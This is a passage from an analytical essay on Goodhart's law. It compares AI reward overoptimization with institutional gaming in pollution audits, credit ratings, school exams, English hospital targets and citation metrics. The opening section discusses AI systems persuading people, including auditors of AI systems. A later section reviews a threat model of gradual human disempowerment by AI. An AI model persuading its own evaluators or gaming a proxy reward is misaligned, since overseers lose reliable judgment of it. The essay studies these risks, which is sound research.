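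The researchers told the systems to persuade, so these results show only that the systems can do it. They don't show that systems rewarded for something else would start persuading the people who judge them, although Hackenburg and colleagues name the auditors of AI systems among the people at risk. The participants were also volunteers in paid surveys who heard one side of an issue from a stranger, whereas a professional auditor can ask for documents and hear the other side.

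Most of the effect wore off among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps when evaluators can revisit a decision, but not when they have already donated money or voted.

The experiment also suggests a defense. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An institution that sets a page limit for submissions and gives its reviewers time to read them already uses a version of this defense, though the page limit excludes some useful information.

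### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A company can also influence an evaluation by choosing the evaluator. Suppose ten honest auditors measure the pollution from one plant, and their readings are correct on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The most favorable of the ten readings will understate the pollution by about 1.5 on average. If the company can choose the auditor who gave that reading, it is doing best-of-n selection on auditors instead of answers. The plant's emissions haven't changed, so the entire improvement in the reading is proxy gap.

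Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also had a reason to lie, because each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial covering 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

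Under the old system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

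The researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits. At plants under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings lay in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'.

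Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56 percent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84 percent. At least a third of the readings that the auditors passed were therefore over the limit, a slightly higher share than in the factory example with weak inspectors.

The trial changed four things for about half the plants. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

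False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. A few dishonest firms therefore can't explain the old system's failure.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Here, unlike with the EU's new emissions test, more accurate reports led to less pollution, presumably because the plants expected penalties.

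The improvement came mainly from reductions in water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped.

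Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. The trial demonstrates a large proxy gap and a way to reduce it. But it had no group of similar plants without audits, so it can't show whether the old audits had left Gujarat more polluted than no audits would have.

Credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues the debt often pays for the rating. In a 2011 study summarized by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

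Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored the ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Both studies compare existing ratings, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the trial in Gujarat. But Griffin and Tang's findings make it harder to blame the errors on ignorance, since the agency's own monitoring team judged more accurately.

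### Institutions that need people less

Evaluators can also lose influence while their judgments stay correct. In the factory example, the inspectors might still catch 90 percent of bad products while the factory sells a growing share of its output to buyers who never read the inspection reports.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's influence over economies and states. According to the paper, these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also so far needed human work and thought, so they have had to keep people able and willing to take part. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to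 workers, and households would have less influence on what companies make. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

They expect these losses to reinforce one another, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend part of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion. The economy could keep growing throughout, and people might get richer in absolute terms for a while, so the usual economic statistics might not show a problem.

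This argument is based on incentives and includes no estimate of how much a government's responsiveness depends on needing its citizens' labor. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but many governments work hard to keep their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people's votes still count in a system that depends on everyone else's work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this scenario strengthens the loss of influence, and none represents people noticing, organizing and pushing back. He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by its own logic, when people have repeatedly changed how societies adopt inventions. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse the process, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. He doesn't find this reassuring, because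 the conflict could be the most serious disruption.

The objection identifies a real gap but overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not, because pressure in one area weakens resistance in another. But they assert this more than they show it, and Jedlička's evidence is a set of historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic. People resist through strikes, votes and boycotts, and a strike costs an employer little once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Opposition is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is also hardest to demonstrate.

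### Can independent evaluators be restored?

The trial in Gujarat is the best reason for optimism, because most of the false reporting disappeared within two years without new technology or better people. If institutions can repair their evaluators this easily, influence over evaluators may cause overoptimization only temporarily.

The repair worked partly because pollution is physical, so engineers could measure it without relying on the judgment of the plant or the auditor. A ministry that doubts its exam results has no comparable way to measure whether children are well educated, and may have to add more judges whom schools can also impress. Wen and colleagues could detect their evaluators' mistakes only because they had chosen tasks with known answers.

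Independent judgement also has to affect the decision. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to users' approval. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when user tests look good. Gujarat's regulator was already willing to act. In the year before the trial, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about one in ten of the plants.

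Rechecking only a sample of readings saves money but requires large penalties. If engineers recheck one reading in five and always recognize a false one, being caught must cost the auditor more than five times what a false reading earns. The engineers must also stay independent. In the two-year trial, plants had little time to get to know them, and the researchers had raised the money for the auditors' fees. The trial therefore didn't test whether the arrangement would survive once plants could influence the engineers or the budget. Industry had already sued unsuccessfully to overturn the audit requirement.

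The trial changed who chose the auditors but did not change the regulator. If the plants had controlled the regulator too, a court or legislature would have had to step in. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence over companies, regulators and legislatures together. Then no one who still answered to people could appoint new auditors.

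## Do real institutions show the same rise and fall?

Europe's car emissions tests and Gujarat's pollution audits both had a large proxy gap, but the data don't show that the target ended up worse than it began in either case. Schools, hospitals and universities have also attached rewards to measures, and researchers have checked some of those measures against independent evidence. They found a good deal of gaming, but also targets that improved despite it. They found no case in which a whole institution clearly got better and then worse as pressure on its proxy rose.

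### What a fair test needs

A researcher who wants to plot the laboratory curve for an institution needs measurements of the proxy over time, an independent measure of the target, and a known change in the pressure to raise the proxy. The independent measure is usually the hardest to find. In schools, for example, a second exam can serve as one only while nobody's job depends on it, because otherwise teachers would prepare children for both exams.

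Suppose three school systems raise the stakes of the same exam in the same year, and a separate test with no stakes measures what the children have learned. The numbers are invented:

| Year | Exam score, all systems | Learning in system A | Learning in system B | Learning in system C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 6 | 120 | 108 | 104 | 101 |
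| 9 | 130 | 112 | 104 | 96 |

In system A, the proxy gap widened but children kept learning more. Learning stopped improving in system B and fell below its starting level in system C. Only system C reached the far end of the laboratory curve, where the whole gain is lost, although all three could easily be described as examples of Goodhart's law. A researcher who stopped after three years couldn't have told the three systems apart.

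Learning can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the exam, so a fair test needs similar schools where the pressure stayed the same. Those schools let the researcher estimate how learning would have changed anyway.

Comparing one level of pressure with none can also miss a peak in between, so an incentive that improves on having none may still be too strong. In the earlier example of a teacher's bonus, education was 1 + s(1 − 2s), where s was the size of the bonus, and it peaked at s = 0.25. Education is 1 with no bonus and 1.08 when s is either 0.1 or 0.4. Both bonuses look equally beneficial, but reducing the larger one toward 0.25 would improve education.

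### High-stakes exams in Texas and Chicago

Texas introduced a state exam, the TAAS, in 1990 and put it fully into effect in 1994. Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the state used the scores in judging teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the rise against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to a sample of students, with no rewards or penalties attached.

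Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores for Texas fourth graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test. The rest of the country improved about as much on the national test, so even that smaller gain may have had nothing to do with the state exam. In fourth-grade math, Texas scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than elsewhere, though part of that period came before the state exam was fully in effect.

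The two tests also showed opposite trends in the score gap between white and Black students. On the state exam, the gap shrank until it was about half as large as on the national test, where it had grown slightly. An official who used the state exam to decide which students needed help would have withdrawn help from students who were still just as far behind.

Some of the difference between the tests could reflect real learning that the national test didn't cover. Klein and colleagues doubt that reading and math can be so different in Texas from elsewhere, and think narrow test preparation is a plausible explanation. The state published its questions after each exam, and the next year's questions looked much the same. But Klein and colleagues didn't investigate the cause directly. They also note that the gains on the national test may be too high, because Texas increasingly excluded students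 with disabilities and more students were dropping out or repeating grades.

Klein and colleagues had become interested in Texas because of odd results from 20 schools where they gave about 2,000 fifth graders three other tests. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between school averages. But those averages correlated with school averages on the state exam at only −0.07 to 0.21. Among individual students, the state exam still correlated with the other tests at 0.42 to 0.53. Coaching could produce this pattern if some schools did much more of it than others, since it would raise a whole school's scores without much changing the order of the students within it. The exam would then still help a teacher find the weaker students in a class, but be almost useless to officials comparing schools. The 20 schools weren't a representative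 sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from them.

In the same year, another team at the research organization RAND, led by David Grissmer, reported that Texas students scored higher on the national test than similar students in other states. Both reports can be right, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated them as directly conflicting. Texas could have had good schools and an exam that exaggerated how quickly they were improving. That makes Texas most like system A in the table, because the proxy gap widened while students did no worse on the national test than before.

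Chicago looks more like system B, but without the early improvement. In 1996–97 the city's public schools introduced a policy that held students and schools accountable for exam results. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that scores then rose sharply compared with both their earlier trend and scores in other large Midwestern cities. But among younger students, the policy produced no gain on a separate, low-stakes state exam. An analysis of individual questions suggested that the rise in scores came from skills specific to the test and from students trying harder.

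Chicago's teachers also moved more students into special education, held some back a grade before the policy required it, and spent less effort on science and social studies. If children learned less science, and no more reading or math, they could have ended up worse off overall. Showing this would require independent science tests in Chicago and in cities without the policy. Researchers are most likely to find a downturn in subjects like science, because most studies of exam incentives don't measure them.

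### Gains under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended this kind of accountability to the whole United States. *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compares states that already had similar systems, where the law changed less, with states that did not. It measures how far each state's scores on the national test departed from their earlier trend after the law took effect. Nobody's job depended on the national test, so this comparison is much fairer than one based on the states' own exams.

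They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade math scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Both weak and strong students gained. Eighth graders also improved in math, especially in groups that had traditionally done badly, but fourth-grade reading didn't improve measurably. An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), also found that the math gains were largest for younger students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

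The math result is hard to reconcile with the view that high-stakes testing only teaches children to take a particular test. It doesn't contradict the Chicago finding, which concerned one city's policy and a different independent exam.

But this study couldn't have found a peak at higher pressure than it examined. The comparison states had accountability systems of their own, so the study estimates the effect of bringing other states up to roughly their level, not of going further. The results also cover only the law's first few years. Congress replaced the law in 2015, so nobody can observe what another decade under the same rules would have done.

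### Waiting times in English hospitals

England probably put more pressure on its hospitals than any of these school systems put on teachers. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for non-emergency treatment and a schedule for tightening it, from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly, while successful managers got more freedom to run their hospitals. Emergency departments and ambulance services had targets too.

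Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this governance by "targets and terror" and describe many ways people gamed it. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to fall below the limit. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until the emergency department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on the wait for a bed by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds.

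Official figures also differed from what patients reported. In 2002/03, 139 of England's 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients reported a stay that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. The official figures were still far too favorable, but patients' reports indicated that emergency departments had become faster.

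Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared waits for non-emergency treatment in England with those in Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 but didn't adopt the new regime. Their estimates imply these changes after 2000, once one removes a trend common to both countries:

| | Average wait | Wait at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
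| Scotland | +12 days | +48 days |
| England | −1 day | −7 days |
| Difference | −13 days | −55 days |

Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from England avoiding an increase in waits, rather than from waits falling below their starting level. Crediting the targets with this benefit assumes that waits in England would otherwise have grown as they did in Scotland. Propper and colleagues think they would have, partly because Wales and Northern Ireland had similar trends. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) separately compared England with Wales and, according to Propper and colleagues, also found that the targets reduced waits.

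False reporting doesn't easily explain the result. Propper and colleagues used hospital records to measure the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, rather than relying on the waiting lists the government used to judge managers. Those records might still omit patients whom hospitals permanently removed from their lists. But English hospitals also admitted about 11 percent more non-emergency patients than expected from the comparison with Scotland, with no sign that they discharged patients sooner or treated fewer emergencies.

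Hospitals did manipulate their lists to some extent, by suspending or removing patients. Propper and colleagues concluded from death rates and other measures of quality that this had not harmed patients. Those measures detect some harms better than others. At one large hospital, staff met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true number was probably higher. A national death rate would not reveal this harm.

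The eye clinic is the clearest case in these records of people harming the true goal by pursuing the proxy. But it concerns one service at one hospital, and no series of measurements shows whether patients benefited at first. The English evidence is consistent with targets that helped most patients and badly harmed a few. Similarly, in the laboratory, the gold score for a single prompt could collapse while the average was still rising. An average isn't enough to decide whether the benefit to most patients justified the harm to the few.

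Fixed targets may have limited the damage. An optimizer in the laboratory keeps increasing the proxy reward for as long as the experimenter lets it, but a hospital that has met a fixed target gains little by beating it. Bevan and Hood describe two related effects in Soviet planning. Managers who could beat a fixed target let their performance slip towards it, and they avoided doing too well when this year's result determined next year's target. Both effects waste ability, but they also stop people from pushing a proxy as far as they could.

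The comparison between Scotland and England also ends early, in March 2004, before the six-month limit applied, because Scotland began to adopt its own waiting-time targets. The government had given each English trust a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based on its targets. The fifth and last ratings came out in July 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), also by Bevan and Hood.

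### Citations and scientific awards

A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and it soon influenced hiring, promotion and funding. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tested how well it agreed with scientific awards. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and ranked them by h-index and by number of awards for each year. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

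In physics, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between researchers' h-index and their scientific awards stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then dropped to zero by 2019. Across all four fields studied and two citation databases, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index also became worse at predicting who would win awards five years later.

The main change Koltun and Hafner identify is the growth in the number of coauthors. The average highly cited physicist had 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. If 1,000 people write a paper that gets 5,000 citations, the h-index credits each of them with all 5,000. When Koltun and Hafner divided the citations equally among authors, the index agreed with awards about as well in 2019 (0.32) as in 1989 (0.28). The ordinary h-index's agreement with awards still declined when they left out people who averaged more than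 100 coauthors, so giant collaborations were an extreme case of a wider change.

This is good evidence that a proxy diverged from an independent measure, but weaker evidence that pressure caused the divergence. Scientists have an incentive to join more author lists when each paper counts in full for every author. But they also have other reasons to work in larger groups, such as sharing expensive equipment, and there was no comparison group of scientists who weren't judged by their citations. The divided index is also untested under pressure. If universities rewarded it, researchers would gain by leaving junior colleagues off their papers.

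Awards measure a scientist's reputation among other scientists, not how much science has advanced. Science could have improved, stagnated or deteriorated while the h-index stopped correlating with awards. The data therefore show that the proxy gap widened but can't show a peak in the target, even though the h-index is still in use, so the record wasn't cut short. They also illustrate a danger of extrapolation, since an analyst in 2010 with twenty years of steady correlations from physics would have had little reason to expect a correlation of zero nine years later.

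### Money supply and Soviet planning

British monetary policy is the case most closely tied to Goodhart's own subject. In the 1980s, the government tried and failed to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, on the idea that prices followed the amount of money in the economy. That relationship broke down once the government relied on it. Bevan and Hood trace Goodhart's law to this failure, but Goodhart had made the observation by 1975, so the targets are better seen as a later test of it.

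This is a better test than the others in one respect, because statisticians already measured inflation independently of the money supply. But many things besides a money target affect inflation, and we can't observe what would have happened without one. To match the laboratory downturn, pursuing the target would have had to make inflation worse than it would have been otherwise, and the measure's failure as a guide doesn't show that it did. The government also didn't keep tightening the same target to see what would happen, and Britain has aimed at inflation directly since 1992.

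The Soviet Union kept up the pressure for much longer, running state enterprises by production targets for about 60 years. Bevan and Hood say the system succeeded at first, industrializing a backward economy, but eventually collapsed. This rise and fall resembles the laboratory curve more than anything in English hospitals or American schools does, but the resemblance doesn't show that the two had the same cause. Enterprises neglected quality because the targets mostly measured quantity, which fits the theory. But some observers blamed the decline on penalties that had become too weak to deter gaming, which would mean the system had too little of one kind of pressure rather than too much.

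The target also had no trustworthy measure. The officials who supervised Soviet enterprises depended on the same production figures as the managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. A plot of those figures over time therefore partly shows what managers wanted their superiors to believe.

### Responses to stronger incentives

Most of these studies compare one regime with another. To locate a peak, a researcher would need a dose-response study, which measures the target at different strengths of the same incentive, with at least three levels and ideally many more.

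Some evidence suggests that gaming responds to the size of the incentive. The economists Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheat on standardized tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year, and find that the frequency responds strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. They say that rules with a sharp cut-off are especially likely to cause such distortion. A school just below the cut-off has a great deal to gain from altering a few answers. But cheating widens the proxy gap without necessarily changing how much children learn.

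The hospital study comes closest to having the horizontal axis of the laboratory graph. For each English hospital, Propper and colleagues defined the pressure in a given quarter as

pressure = patients who will exceed the limit unless treated this quarter / all patients waiting.

If 2,000 patients are waiting and 300 of them will exceed the limit within three months, the pressure is 300/2,000, or 0.15. If a stricter limit raises the 300 to 500, the pressure rises to 0.25. When the regime began, hospitals faced very different pressure under the same national rule, which makes it easier to separate the target's effect from managers' choices. Afterward, a hospital's own actions affected its pressure, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

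Like the size of a bonus, this is no substitute for KL divergence. The model's general form also gives pressure a single coefficient, so it fits a straight line. This is a sensible way to test whether pressure helps or harms on average. But if care improved under moderate pressure and got worse under severe pressure, the two effects could cancel and leave the line nearly flat.

A study would need to be larger to find a peak than to find a benefit. In the teacher example, a bonus of 0.1 raises education by 0.08 compared with no bonus, while the difference between the peak and a bonus of 0.4 is only 0.045. Detecting the smaller difference with equal confidence would take about three times as many schools in each group. Governments also have little reason to pay for such a trial, since it would expose some children to an incentive that researchers suspect is too strong.

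The failure to observe a peak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The pressure on American schools may have stayed below the level at which learning declines. English hospitals may have avoided a general decline because their targets measured something patients wanted and gave managers little reason to do more than meet them. Elsewhere, people may have revised the measure in time. These explanations imply different outcomes under stronger pressure, and we can't tell from the existing data which is right.

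### Which cases researchers study

The published cases aren't a random sample of metrics. Klein and colleagues looked into Texas after they noticed an anomaly, and the state had first attracted attention because its scores had risen so dramatically. Researchers have less to explain when a metric works as intended, and people seldom retell such cases.

Selective reporting could make harmful metrics look much more common than they are. Suppose governments introduce 1,000 metrics and 100 of them leave the target worse off. Researchers write about half of those 100 but only 5 percent of the other 900. The literature then contains 50 harmful metrics and 45 others, so more than half of the published cases are failures, although only a tenth of all the metrics left the target worse off.

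Other biases work in the opposite direction and hide failures. Governments advertise their successes, as Texas did, and often decide what data gets collected. Bevan and Hood point out that nobody systematically audited English hospitals' performance figures, many of which came from the hospitals themselves. They suggest that officials may have preferred not to look. The evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries and spot checks, so there may have been much more gaming. In one set of spot checks, auditors found reporting errors at 19 of 41 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three.

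Replacing a bad metric also hides some of the evidence. If a government drops a measure as soon as the harm becomes obvious, researchers will have many records of the early stages and few of the late ones, where the laboratory curve falls furthest. Measures that survive for decades are more likely to be ones that never did much damage, so a long record without a downturn is less reassuring than it looks. A short record may have ended just before a downturn or long before it.

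A better sample would start with metrics chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every performance target a government introduced in a given year. Researchers could set up an independent measure for each target at the start and keep it running for ten years, even if the government dropped the target.
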